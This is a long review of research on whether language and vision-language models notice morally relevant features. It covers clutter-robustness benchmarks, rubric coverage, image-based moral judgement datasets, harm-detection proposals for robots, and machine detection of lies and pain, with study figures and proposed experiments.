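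The researchers asked eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every morally relevant feature of each vignette. They then asked again after adding clutter. Depending on the condition, they put one of Shaw and colleagues' 30 texts or an unrelated chat before the vignette, or added irrelevant details to the story itself.

In one vignette, Anika Patel wants to pay an agency to care for elderly relatives instead of dividing the work at the family's New Year gathering. Her father thinks the tradition binds the family together, while she thinks it pressures the same women into unpaid work. In the cluttered version, a clock ticks, chairs creak, a spoon taps a glass, and Anika works as a nurse.

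To compare the two lists, the researchers used a program that turns each text into 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cosine similarity measures how close two sets of numbers are, with 1 as the maximum. For each feature in one list, they found the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores of these best matches.

Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. Because any two lists of moral considerations are somewhat alike, the researchers also compared each model's answers to unrelated vignettes, which gave floors of 0.57 to 0.69. Every model scored at least 0.16 above its own floor. The measure can also detect a serious failure, since a tiny model with half a billion parameters, tested as a further check, scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions.

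In most conditions, clutter changed how many features the models listed. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues think the models were mainly dividing up the same content differently, but they acknowledge that their measure might be too coarse to pick up real changes.

An average match score can hide one important omission. Suppose a model lists eight features of a clean vignette. Seven have a match of 0.88 in its list for the cluttered version, but the eighth is missing, so its best match is an unrelated feature at 0.60. The average is (7 × 0.88 + 0.60) / 8, or 0.845, which is a typical score in the study. But if the missing feature is that Rob took the money, the model has failed on that vignette.

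The scores would be easier to interpret with a ceiling, which researchers could estimate by asking a model about the same clean vignette on two separate occasions and comparing its two lists. If those lists also scored about 0.85, the clutter probably did no harm, whereas a score of 0.95 would mean it probably did.

#### Why a stable answer can be wrong

A model gets a high stability score if it overlooks the same feature in both versions of a vignette. It also gets one if it gives much the same list for every story, such as honesty, fairness and the welfare of everyone involved, though a completely generic list would also raise the model's floor. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues state that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient. They rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean vignettes, but those comparisons mostly used other models and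 other cases.

A change in a model's list can also be an improvement. Two experts checked 30 of the cluttered vignettes and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. But a family deciding who should look after its elderly members might well care that Anika is a nurse. A model that added this to its list would lose no similarity when the researchers matched the clean list against the cluttered one, but would probably lose some when they matched the cluttered list against the clean one.

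The moral content of the clean vignettes was also unusually explicit, because the researchers gave priority to vignettes whose vocabulary was most strongly associated with the intended moral foundations. The Patel vignette ends by saying that Anika must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty sometimes means revising inherited roles. That sentence remains in the version that adds the clock and the spoon. MORPH-1K therefore tests whether models can keep track of features that the text points out, but not whether they would notice those features without such cues.

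### Knowing a consideration and bringing it up

A model can recognise that something matters and still leave it out of an answer. Evidence for this comes from *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each dilemma, listing the points a good analysis should cover. Another language model checks whether an answer covers them, and more important points earn more credit.

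*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that three leading models scored only 68% to 72% when they answered freely on a sample of 100 dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar then gave the models the philosophers' task of writing rubrics, and the models' rubrics covered 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' rubrics.

| Model | Free answer | Model's own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
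| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 86% |

A free answer is therefore a poor measure of what a model can recognise. People giving advice don't usually mention every consideration they can think of. But users see only the answer, so if it leaves out that a plan would hurt somebody, it makes little practical difference to them whether the model could have listed that point in a rubric.

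The small models' results are a reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B covered the philosophers' points slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Gemini is far more capable and gave much better free answers. Small models may be able to identify most of what matters. The test may also have been easy to pass, because a long list of fairly general points will match many points on someone else's list.

Zhu and Lazar found that the models' rubrics also contained more than twice as many unmatched considerations as the philosophers' did. They see this as a sign of how many things can bear on a moral problem, but some of the unmatched considerations could be trivial, and the count doesn't separate those from the important ones. Zhu and Lazar also report that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s requirement that they be general, and that rewriting them to meet it raised models' scores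 by an average of 18.4 points.

All of this concerns written dilemmas, where a reader already knows there is a moral problem. Zhu and Lazar don't claim that the result applies to messier settings.

### Can all these results be right?

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Shaw and colleagues mostly measured verdicts, while MORPH-1K measures lists of features. The two studies used some of the same distracting texts. After reading about the drunk at the station, a model could notice the same things but judge them more harshly, which would count as instability in Shaw and colleagues' study but stability in MORPH-1K. The Reddit results support this explanation, since the verdicts changed but the values mentioned did not.

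Loaded words such as "betray" and "obligation" may matter more than added detail. Kilov and colleagues removed such words from their new vignettes in 2025, and some models did worse than the lay answers. The MORPH-1K vignettes kept them, and eight models did well despite the added detail. We should expect both results if models depend partly on loaded words.

The studies also used different models. Those in the 2025 experiments were several generations behind the MORPH-1K models, which also had time to reason before answering. Shaw and colleagues used mostly small models because they had limited computing power, and they allowed only a few words of output for the clear-cut choices. Newer models may have got better at noticing what matters without being prompted. None of the studies compares old and new models on the same uncued cases, so we can't tell how much of the difference this explains.

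An experiment to separate these explanations would start with new stories, each containing a few morally relevant facts that the researchers chose in advance. Each story would come in four versions, with or without loaded words and with or without clutter. Old and new models and a random sample of ordinary people would read the same versions and give a list of features and a verdict. Someone would then rewrite all the lists in one plain style so that judges could compare their content.

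If models found fewer facts than people only when the loaded words were missing, that would suggest they had relied on vocabulary. If clutter alone hurt models' performance more than people's, the problem would more likely be attention. If old models failed and new ones didn't, the 2025 result would be mainly of historical interest. Such an experiment would also need far more than 12 stories. Researchers need about 1,100 independent observations of each reader to distinguish one who finds 80% of the facts from one who finds 75%, by the usual statistical standards.

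The stories should also vary in ways that do matter. In one version, Mrs Okafor might hand Rob the cash and a shopping list. A reader who understands the case should then stop mentioning theft, but one who lists theft whenever a carer takes cash will still mention it. Such changes would expose a model that gives generic answers, but MORPH-1K doesn't include any.

Haas and colleagues make a similar demand in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral performance (giving appropriate answers) from moral competence (giving them because of the considerations that matter). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed co-author Joshua May, they want test questions that can't have appeared in the models' training data, and they want researchers to vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example,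 lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week is irrelevant.

Haas and colleagues also call for tests that repeat a question in different formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open form. Since moral norms vary between cultures, they suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. When testing moral sensitivity, this matters more for some features than others. Readers almost anywhere would want to know that Rob took the money, but whether Anika's refusal to join the ritual is disrespectful depends much more on the family's culture.

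### Noticing in the middle of another task

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks such as handling email or updating records with little supervision. They have to find what matters in the material they are working with rather than in a prepared vignette, usually while trying to do something else.

Researchers have rarely tested this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, found in searches that ended in July 2025. By their count, only one paper, a 2021 study by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that used text adventure games, gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the morally relevant details. Only two used interactive scenarios, and only three examined whether models recognise that they need more information. About a third looked at how models deal with morally relevant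 features, but some did so indirectly, by varying a scenario and seeing whether the verdict changed.

Snoswell and colleagues think that a neatly packaged case does 99% of the work for the model, though the figure is rhetorical. They propose giving a model the data that working agents act on, along with records of the agents' reasoning and actions, and asking it to find what matters morally in them. They also warn against showing the model only the part where something important happens, because that selection is itself a cue, and the model should have to recognise on its own that a moral question has come up.

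They also argue that researchers should stop scoring models against a single correct answer, since reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They would instead check whether a model's verdicts are within reasonable bounds, whether it can justify them, and whether it is consistent. This makes sense for judging a model's answer about what Dana should do about Rob, but it is less convincing for testing what a model notices, because researchers who put a theft into a set of records know it is there.

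A test could use the accounts of Dana's employer. Researchers would ask an agent to find out why the month's totals don't add up. The records would contain hundreds of ordinary entries, but they would also show cash missing from several confused clients, each time on a day when Rob visited. An agent could correct every total without mentioning this. If it did, the researchers could then ask whether anything in the records was worrying. An agent that then described the pattern could detect it but hadn't raised it, while one that still saw nothing would have the more basic problem of not recognizing the pattern even when asked.

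The test should include months in which nothing is wrong, so that an agent that always suspects the carers doesn't get full marks.

To compare models with humans, ordinary bookkeepers would have to do the same task under the same instructions. Kilov and colleagues write that people filter out irrelevant detail effortlessly, as when someone comes across an injured person in the street. That may be true of an obvious injury, but John, on the subway, missed the standing woman's discomfort, and a bookkeeper busy with the totals might overlook Rob.

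## Can models recognise moral features in images?

A written description such as "Rob took two £20 notes from the purse" already singles out the theft, whereas a model given a photograph of the scene has to pick it out from everything else in view. Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can do this to some extent, but they often rely on the accompanying text more than people do.

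### From pixels to a moral label

Most vision-language models work in roughly the same way. A program cuts the image into small squares, and a neural network called an image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that reflects what is in and around it. A further step converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with a question, such as "Is anyone here in distress?", and writes an answer.

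Suppose the picture shows the man lying on the pavement, with blood on his sleeve. A model could go wrong in several ways:

- It doesn't see the blood, perhaps because the stain covers only a few pixels.
- It sees the blood but doesn't connect it to the question. If someone asks it to describe the picture, it mentions a red stain, but if someone asks about distress, it answers that the man is resting.
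- It lets the text override the picture. The caption reads "Street performer takes a lunch break", and the model goes along with it.

Researchers can find out why a model misjudges an image by changing one part of the test at a time. If the model answers correctly from an accurate written description but not from the picture, it either missed a relevant detail, such as blood, or failed to use it. Asking the model to describe the picture will usually show which. If its answer stays the same when the picture is removed, it was probably relying on the accompanying text.

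### Three collections of moral images

Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) created *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* to give psychologists pictures for experiments. They asked several hundred people to find photographs that represented ideas such as cruelty, theft or teamwork. They kept 2,941 photographs, and another 2,716 people rated them on scales from 1 to 5. One scale ran from immoral to moral, and five others measured how much a picture made the rater think of each moral foundation. Each photograph received an average of about 35 ratings on each scale.

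Individual raters did not agree very well. Crone and colleagues estimated that differences between pictures, rather than between raters, accounted for 40% to 60% of the variation in single ratings on the moral scale and less than 40% on each of the foundations, with care the highest and fairness the lowest. Averages were much more reliable. If the pictures account for only 20% of the variation in single ratings, for instance, they account for 25 × 0.2 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or 86%, of the variation in averages of 25 ratings. A model could therefore be some way off the average and still be closer to it than a typical person.

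The foundation ratings also measure what a picture brings to mind, which isn't the same as what it shows. For example, every rater saw a photograph of the scales of justice, which probably made many of them think of fairness, although it shows no one being treated fairly or unfairly.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,481 pairs of real photographs and short texts from the internet for *MORALISE*. Their annotators sorted the moral violations into 13 topics, such as harm, loyalty and discrimination, and recorded whether the picture or the text mainly conveyed each violation. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a model does worse when the evidence is in the picture. Some of the texts convey the violation without the picture, such as one about a man who locks a dog in a car on a hot day.

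Lin and colleagues asked 19 models whether the behaviour in each pair was morally wrong. Google's Gemma 3 did best, with 89.6%, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 89.0%. The weakest model, an early version of LLaVA, scored 65%. Three OpenAI models averaged 95% on violations of justice but only 80% on sanctity.

Lin and colleagues' labelling method gives a rough idea of how well one person would do. They accepted a label if at least 83% of the annotators agreed on it, and otherwise asked two senior experts to decide. A typical annotator therefore agreed with the labels that didn't go to the experts at least 83% of the time, and possibly much more often, so 89.6% could be better or worse than one person's score. Lin and colleagues also discarded pairs on which the experts could not agree, which makes the test easier for models and people.

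Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *MM-MoralBench* from computer-generated scenes, which let them change one detail and keep the rest. They started with 116 short descriptions of moral violations, had a language model write ten variations of each, and turned these into pictures with speech bubbles. In one, a boy points at a teammate who has missed a goal and says "Haha! You missed it!" To make the acceptable version of a scene, they kept the picture and changed the speech bubble, here to "Let's try again."

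GPT-5 did best of the 27 models in a later version of the benchmark, judging 77% of these scenes correctly, where guessing would give 50%. But the two versions of each scene differ only in their words, so this task tests reading in context more than recognising cruelty from a face or a gesture.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one scene, a man on a train says that he will take the seat next to a woman. The reference label is "not morally wrong", and a small Qwen model gave the same answer. A version of the same model that reasons at length before answering produced arguments for and against the view that the man was harassing her, then labelled his behaviour wrong. That counts as a false positive, but a person's judgement might depend on how many other seats were free.

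Yan and colleagues also replaced the pictures with written descriptions to find out where the errors came from. They counted an error as one of visual understanding if the model was right about the description but wrong about the picture, and as one of moral reasoning if it was wrong about both. Within the same family, larger models made fewer visual errors than smaller ones but about as many moral errors. Across all the benchmark's tasks, the small model mPLUG-Owl2 scored 68% with descriptions and 48% with pictures. GPT-5 did slightly better with pictures, at 77% compared with 73%, so poor vision does not limit its score on this test.

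Yan and colleagues took their human comparison from an earlier survey in which people read descriptions of violations. About 89% of respondents judged the sanctity violations to be wrong, whereas GPT-5 scored 64% on sanctity, its worst foundation. The survey isn't a proper baseline, because the respondents saw no pictures and GPT-5's score also includes other tasks, such as naming the foundation that a scene violates.

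The researchers also tried 50 generated video clips, again without a human score for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 84% of them correctly, compared with 76% for still images. In a set this small, that difference amounts to about four clips.

### Different actions in the same picture

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared models with individual people more directly. It paired 8,444 images with 21,977 written actions, usually several to an image, so a model can't tell from the image alone which of its actions is more acceptable.

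Three annotators rated each action from 1 to 5 for how morally acceptable it was in the setting shown. They also said whether the text, the image or both had determined their rating. For 82% of the actions, the majority said the image had played a part. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.74 for the ratings.

In one example, the picture shows a visibly overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. One action is accepting an opened bottle of water from the older adult, who is a stranger. From the text alone, this sounds risky, because a stranger could have put something in the water. The annotators rated it as neutral and said they had used both the text and the picture. Another action is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle, which is clearly wrong even in hot weather. A model that combines the text with the picture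 should rate accepting the water higher than pressuring someone to drink. A model that reacts mainly to "opened bottle" and "stranger" might rate the two actions the same, or even rate the pressuring higher.

Park and colleagues tested this on pairs of actions whose average human ratings were at least one point apart. A model got a full point for giving the higher rating to the action that people preferred and half a point for a tie, so guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models, each with three prompts. For the human score, they compared each annotator's ordering with the average of the other two.

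| Actions included | One annotator | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 53–62% |
| Without those on which annotators disagreed most | 80% | 58–66% |

The models therefore scored about ten percentage points or more below the average-human standard, though the comparison is not perfectly even. Park and colleagues appear to have selected the pairs using all three annotators' ratings, including those of the person being scored, which would raise that person's score. But each person was scored against the average of the other two annotators, a less reliable target than the average of three used for the models, which would lower it. Neither difference seems likely to account for the whole gap.

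Ties may partly explain the models' scores. Suppose a model gives both actions the same rating in 40% of pairs and orders 65% of the rest correctly. Because a tie counts as half a correct answer, the model scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.65, or 59%. When the researchers told the models to reason before answering, the models' ratings tended to bunch together. Claude Opus 4.7 gave one of its two most common ratings to 79% of the actions, up from 63%, and its score fell from 58% to 53%. A model might do better if asked directly which of the two actions was worse.

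Other results from the same test are so poor that they raise doubts about the test itself. The models' ratings were 1.2 to 1.6 points away from the human average. Judging by the ratings in the whole collection, someone who ignored the picture and text and always answered 4 would have been only about 0.9 points off. A model could do this badly even if it ranked the actions in the same order as people, just by giving stricter ratings. But the small models could barely separate unacceptable actions from the rest. Given one action that people found unacceptable and one that they didn't, these models would rate the unacceptable one lower only 52% to 54% of the time, counting ties as half. For the larger models, the figure was 51% to 69%.

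This is hard to reconcile with how well such models judge written situations. The errors may come from how the models process the pictures, but they could also come from the labels or the instructions. To find out, researchers could run the models on the written actions alone and have a new group of people rate a sample of the pairs.

#### Does the picture change the verdict?

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4o decide whether the verdict in each model explanation depended on the picture, the text or both. Human checkers agreed with its answers 71.5% of the time. Where people had relied on the picture, between 54% and 79% of the models' explanations did not rely on it. Many described the picture and then gave a verdict that followed from the written action alone. Claude Opus 4.7 did this most often, although it hardly ever invented visual details.

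The researchers then replaced the picture with a grey patch and asked for a new rating. Even when the explanation had seemed to depend on the picture, the rating changed by a point or more in only 31% to 44% of cases. When the explanation had depended on the text, replacing the written action with a placeholder changed the rating in 49% to 66% of cases.

That comparison is lopsided, because removing the action leaves nothing to judge, whereas a model without the picture can still infer a likely setting. People can do that too, so we would need to know how often their ratings change without the picture. Still, together with the explanations, the result suggests that the text often determines these models' judgments.

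Another limitation is that Park and colleagues generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL·E 3, which are both fairly old. They repeated part of the analysis with 1,000 real photographs and got similar results, but only on overall measures such as a ranking score on which every model had already reached at least 0.93. This is weak evidence about whether models would order pairs of actions better in real photographs. The annotators all lived in the United States or Britain. The three companies whose large models Park and colleagues tested have since released newer ones.

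### Moral distinctions that fade in pictures

In *MM-SCALE*, the text often crowded out the picture. Pictures can also weaken distinctions that a model makes in text. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models the same dilemmas in three forms:

- a short text
- a picture in the style of a sandbox video game, with the description of the dilemma printed in it
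- a caption that the model had written itself from the picture, including a transcription of the printed description

They generated 84,240 samples, varying such things as how many people would live or die, whether the decision-maker stood to gain, and who the people were. They also checked that the models could transcribe the printed text accurately.

In one experiment, each model had to choose whether to sacrifice some people to save others. With text, Llama 3.2 90B chose the sacrifice about 10% of the time when ten people would die for every one saved, and about 60% of the time when ten would be saved for every one who died. With pictures, it chose the sacrifice 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA 1.6 rarely chose the sacrifice with text but almost always did with pictures, even when ten people would die to save one.

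The next table shows how two other features changed the odds that a model would act. A number below 1 means the feature made the model less likely to act, and a number above 1 means it made the model more likely to.

| Feature of the dilemma | Model | Text | Caption | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harming someone is the means of saving others | Llama 3.2 90B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| Harming someone is the means of saving others | GPT-4o-mini | no significant effect | 0.98 | 1.16 |
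| The decision-maker benefits | LLaVA 1.6 34B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

LLaVA leaned somewhat against acting for personal gain when given the dilemma as text, but clearly favoured it when given the dilemma as a picture.

When the models worked from their own captions, they responded to the number of lives at stake much as they did when given the text. They must therefore have been able to extract the numbers from the picture, but they made little use of them when judging it directly. Writing a caption may also have helped by putting the facts into words first. If so, telling a model to describe a picture before judging it could bring its judgements closer to those it makes from text, though reasoning in words did not reliably help the models in *MM-SCALE*.

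In text, the models favoured saving women over men, poor people over rich people, and humans over animals. With pictures, nearly all these preferences shrank towards zero. We might be glad to lose some of them. A model that stops favouring women over men hasn't necessarily become worse at perceiving what matters, but one that stops favouring humans over animals probably has.

Another experiment used the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one group of people instead of another. For the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the number of lives accounted for about 22% of the influence on its decisions when it worked from captions, but less than 5% when it worked from pictures. The share for the characters' race, gender and profession rose from 58% to 95%. These are shares of a total that may itself have shrunk, so the rise doesn't show that the model became more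 prejudiced overall.

Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent across the three forms than the 8B version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was more consistent than most of the other models, so inconsistency may shrink as models improve. Yang and colleagues compared each model with itself rather than with people, whose choices may well also change when they can see the victims. Liu, Wang and colleagues report in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* that small changes to an image or its text often flip models' verdicts even when the moral situation stays the same.

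### Does training on moral labels help?

A model that fails to connect what it sees with what matters morally might learn to do so from examples with moral labels. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) tried this in *MoralCLIP* with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. CLIP was originally trained to give similar numbers to a picture and its caption, so it groups pictures mostly by subject and appearance.

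Condez and colleagues first trained a classifier on the photographs and ratings in the Socio-Moral Image Database. For each moral foundation, it labels a picture as showing a virtue, a vice or neither. They used it to label thousands more pictures from other collections, which gave them 15,000 in total. They then trained CLIP to give similar numbers to pictures and captions with similar moral labels, using this measure of similarity:

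moral similarity = 2 × (number of labels in common) / (number of different labels in total) − 1

Suppose a picture shows the virtues of care and loyalty, and a caption expresses only care. They have one of two labels in common, so their moral similarity is 2 × 1/2 − 1, or 0. Identical labels give 1, and no labels in common gives −1.

Condez and colleagues tested the model on photographs from the database that they had kept out of training. For each photograph, the model ranked other pictures by similarity, and it scored well if pictures sharing at least one moral label with it came near the top. The average score was 42% for the original CLIP and 72% after training with the moral labels. Training on the same pictures and captions without those labels raised the score only to 43%, so nearly all of the gain came from the labels.

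In one example, the researchers searched for pictures similar to a black-and-white photograph of a handshake. The original CLIP returned other black-and-white photographs. MoralCLIP returned pictures of people talking, people working together and a person with a dog, which have more to do with cooperation and care.

But most of the training labels came from the classifier, which was not very accurate. Condez and colleagues had people label 200 of the pictures and compared the classifier's labels with the majority's. Cohen's kappa was 0.45 for care, 0.23 for fairness and 0.02 for authority. The people didn't agree well with each other either, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.42.

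MoralCLIP therefore shows that moral labels can change which pictures a model treats as alike. A ranking test with such broad labels can't show whether the model would recognise cruelty in an unfamiliar photograph as reliably as a person would. A picture of a nurse and a picture of a puppy can both count as care without the model detecting that anybody needs help.

### Moral-scene assessment

A machine could look for anyone in a picture who might get hurt before giving the picture a moral label. Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, calls this moral-scene assessment. The proposal starts from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. To follow it, a robot has to recognise human beings, know how they get injured, and recognise what could injure them. More generally, Greenberg wants machines to find the minds in a scene that could suffer, and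 then whatever endangers them.

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, describe how such a system could work. Greenberg is one of the co-authors. Suppose a robot sees a kitchen in which a toddler is sitting on the floor near a grape while her father cooks:

1. Vision software identifies the objects and their attributes. The grape is small and round, and the pan is hot.
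2. It identifies the people and their vulnerabilities. The toddler puts things in her mouth and has a narrow airway.
3. A knowledge graph, which is a network of stored facts, links attributes to vulnerabilities. Small, round objects can block a narrow airway.
4. The system concludes that the grape endangers the toddler but not her father.

This system defines danger as a relation between a thing and someone it could harm. A program that used only a list of dangerous objects would flag the knife on the father's chopping board and miss the grape.

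In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) propose to get the facts for the knowledge graph from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". These are thick concepts, and the descriptive part of their meaning is how a harm happens. To analyse "crush", for example, one might ask what does the crushing, how heavy it has to be and which parts of the body can't withstand it. They suggest that human analysts do this with the help of language models.

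This approach has two advantages over asking a model for a verdict. The system looks for people in danger without being asked, which is a form of moral sensitivity. Mistakes are also easier to trace, since an engineer could check whether the system missed the toddler, missed the grape or lacked the information that toddlers can choke on grapes.

However, the links can't all be as simple as the one between grapes and airways. Hutler and colleagues point out that a surgical robot must accept the incision it makes as part of the operation, but treat an accidental nick to an artery as a harm. Both are cuts, and telling them apart takes knowledge of what the surgery is for. They also want the system to cover emotional harms and harms to dignity. A humiliating remark has no attribute as easy to store as "small and round", and defining what makes it humiliating is likely to raise the same difficulties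 as defining cruelty.

Hutler and colleagues were still developing their system when they wrote their paper, which gives no accuracy figures for it. Researchers could test it by showing photographs of kitchens to the system, to a general-purpose vision-language model and to a group of ordinary people, then counting the hazards each missed and the harmless objects each flagged.

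## What happens when the morally relevant fact is hidden from view?

The kitchen photograph shows both the toddler and the grape, but many other morally relevant facts leave little trace in what a judge gets to see. People broadly agree that lying means trying to make someone believe what you think is false, but a recording of a sentence doesn't show what the speaker believed. A signed consent form doesn't show whether a relative bullied the patient into signing it. People can agree on what counts as a lie or as consent and still be unable to tell whether a particular case qualifies.

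Suppose 100 photographs each show a man lying still on a pavement with his eyes shut. Sixty of the men are asleep and 40 are unconscious, but the photographs look alike. Someone labelling them can do no better than answer "asleep" every time, which gives an accuracy of 60% and a balanced accuracy of 50% but misses all 40 men who need help. A hundred annotators could do this and agree perfectly. Training a model on a million similar photographs wouldn't help, even if hospital records supplied the correct labels.

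Now suppose that 20 of the unconscious men have slightly blue lips, and none of the sleepers do. An observer who notices this gets those 20 right, along with the 60 sleepers among the other 80 men. In general, the best accuracy anyone can reach is the sum, over every kind of evidence, of:

share of cases with that evidence × probability of the likelier answer given that evidence

Here that is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. A machine might detect a faint blue tint that people overlook, and so do better than they do. To get beyond 80%, it would need another kind of evidence, such as a pulse.

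### Lying

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths when they have only the speaker to judge by. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined studies of 24,483 judges without special training or aids and found that they were right 54% of the time on average. The judges believed lies more often than they doubted truths, correctly identifying 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

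*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tests two common explanations: people may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to look for. People have firm ideas about how liars behave. For example, they strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). But a 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues suggested that most behavioural signs of lying are faint and unreliable. If that is right, teaching people what to look for can't help them much.

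Language models with no special training in detecting lies do it about as well as people. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could tell truthful statements from deceptive ones. The 700 statements included hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews in which students denied cheating at a trivia game. The models were right 54.6% of the time and called 58.3% of the statements truthful. If half of the statements were lies, as the researchers intended, the models recognised about 63% of truths and 46% of lies, which is close to the human pattern.

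The same researchers had already run 12 experiments with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Markowitz and Levine (2025) report in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* that the model's best accuracy was 57.7%, for statements about how people felt about their friends. In another experiment it caught most of the lies, but only because it called nearly everything a lie, according to a university news story, Higley's *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (2025).

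| Judge | Lies caught | Truths recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2006 review | 47% | 61% | 54% |
| Four language models, 2026 | about 46% | about 63% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment, 2025 | 85.8% | 19.5% | 52.7% |

In the 2026 study, Markowitz and Levine also told the models the main principles of one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy varied little, from 50.9% with the least helpful theory to 58.8% with the most helpful, and supplying passages from the original research made no difference to it. But the share of statements that the models called truthful ranged from 32% to 88%. The theories had given the models a rule for judging statements when the evidence was poor, but no additional evidence.

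Programs trained to detect lies appear to do much better. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), Loconte, Festor and colleagues combined results for 3,653 such text-based programs and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4%. This is 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of people in the 2006 review, but the people and the programs were tested on different statements, and most of the programs were trained on labelled statements from the same collection as their test statements.

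Training can teach a lie-detection program things that have nothing to do with lying. About a quarter of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program could score well on these by learning differences in how the two groups write. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers tested a program on a separate dataset, and in some earlier studies it fell to chance when a program trained on one kind of lie was tested on another. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth someone could verify.

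Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy at detecting lies from words has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, partly because careful manual methods reach about the same level. Large language models scored slightly below simple statistical programs, but the search for studies ended in March 2025, and most of those studies had not trained the models for the task. The ceiling therefore reflects what researchers have achieved so far. Newer models may find more clues in a liar's words, but they can't detect a lie from its wording if a truthful statement would be worded the same way.

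#### What twelve seconds of film leave out

*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) separates the evidence used to label a clip from the evidence given to the model being tested. Bian, Liang and colleagues cut 29,480 clips of up to 12 seconds from films and from games in which players hide their roles. Each clip has one of six labels for how the speaker handles information, such as disclosing everything, withholding part of the truth, evading the question or making something up. AI systems assigned the labels using the whole film or game and a script or a record of the players' roles. Two graduate students given the same evidence for 100 of the clips agreed with each other on 83%.

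In a clip from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell that will interest him. The clip's label is "selective withholding" because the rest of the story shows that she is deliberately not telling him what it is, but the clip itself doesn't establish this.

The models had only the clips. Before training on the collection, the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni chose the right label 26% of the time, below the 30% it would have scored by always answering "full disclosure". Training raised its score to 53%. Some of that gain may have come from recognising the setting, since most full disclosures are in films and most evasions are in games. If the test clips have the same mix as the whole collection, a program that answered "full disclosure" for every film and "evasion" for every game would score about 49%. Training also reduced the share of selective withholding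 cases that the model found, from 47% to 16%.

Bian and colleagues did not test people on the clips alone, so the students' 83% can't be compared with the models' results. People who saw only Becky's remark might also do badly.

### Pain and distress

Almost everyone agrees that pain matters, and the standard way to find out whether someone is in pain is to ask, but some patients can't answer. According to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, pain affects up to 57% of people with dementia who are admitted to hospital unexpectedly. Staff often fail to detect it, partly because they may not know how a particular patient shows pain. *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, a study of patients waking from anaesthesia, adds that health professionals may systematically underestimate how severe pain is. The typical human error therefore seems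 to be missing pain that is there. Nobody can give a simple figure for staff accuracy with patients who can't speak, because there is no report from the patient to check the staff's judgment against.

Automated systems usually look at the face. One common scale, which *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* describes, is the Prkachin–Solomon Pain Index. It adds up the strength of four movements:

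pain score = brow lowering + eye tightening + nose wrinkling or lip raising + eye closure

The first three terms run from 0 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the maximum is 16. A man squinting into the sun, with a brow score of 3 and an eye-tightening score of 4, gets 7 without being in pain, while a patient who keeps a straight face gets 0 however much it hurts. A program could measure every movement perfectly and still misjudge how much pain each of them is in.

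Faces are also an unreliable guide to emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that people express the same emotion in very different ways and make the same face for different reasons. Angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and people also scowl when concentrating. The signs of acute pain may be more consistent than those of anger, but "distress" covers fear and grief as well as pain, so a program that looks for distress in faces has to deal with this variation.

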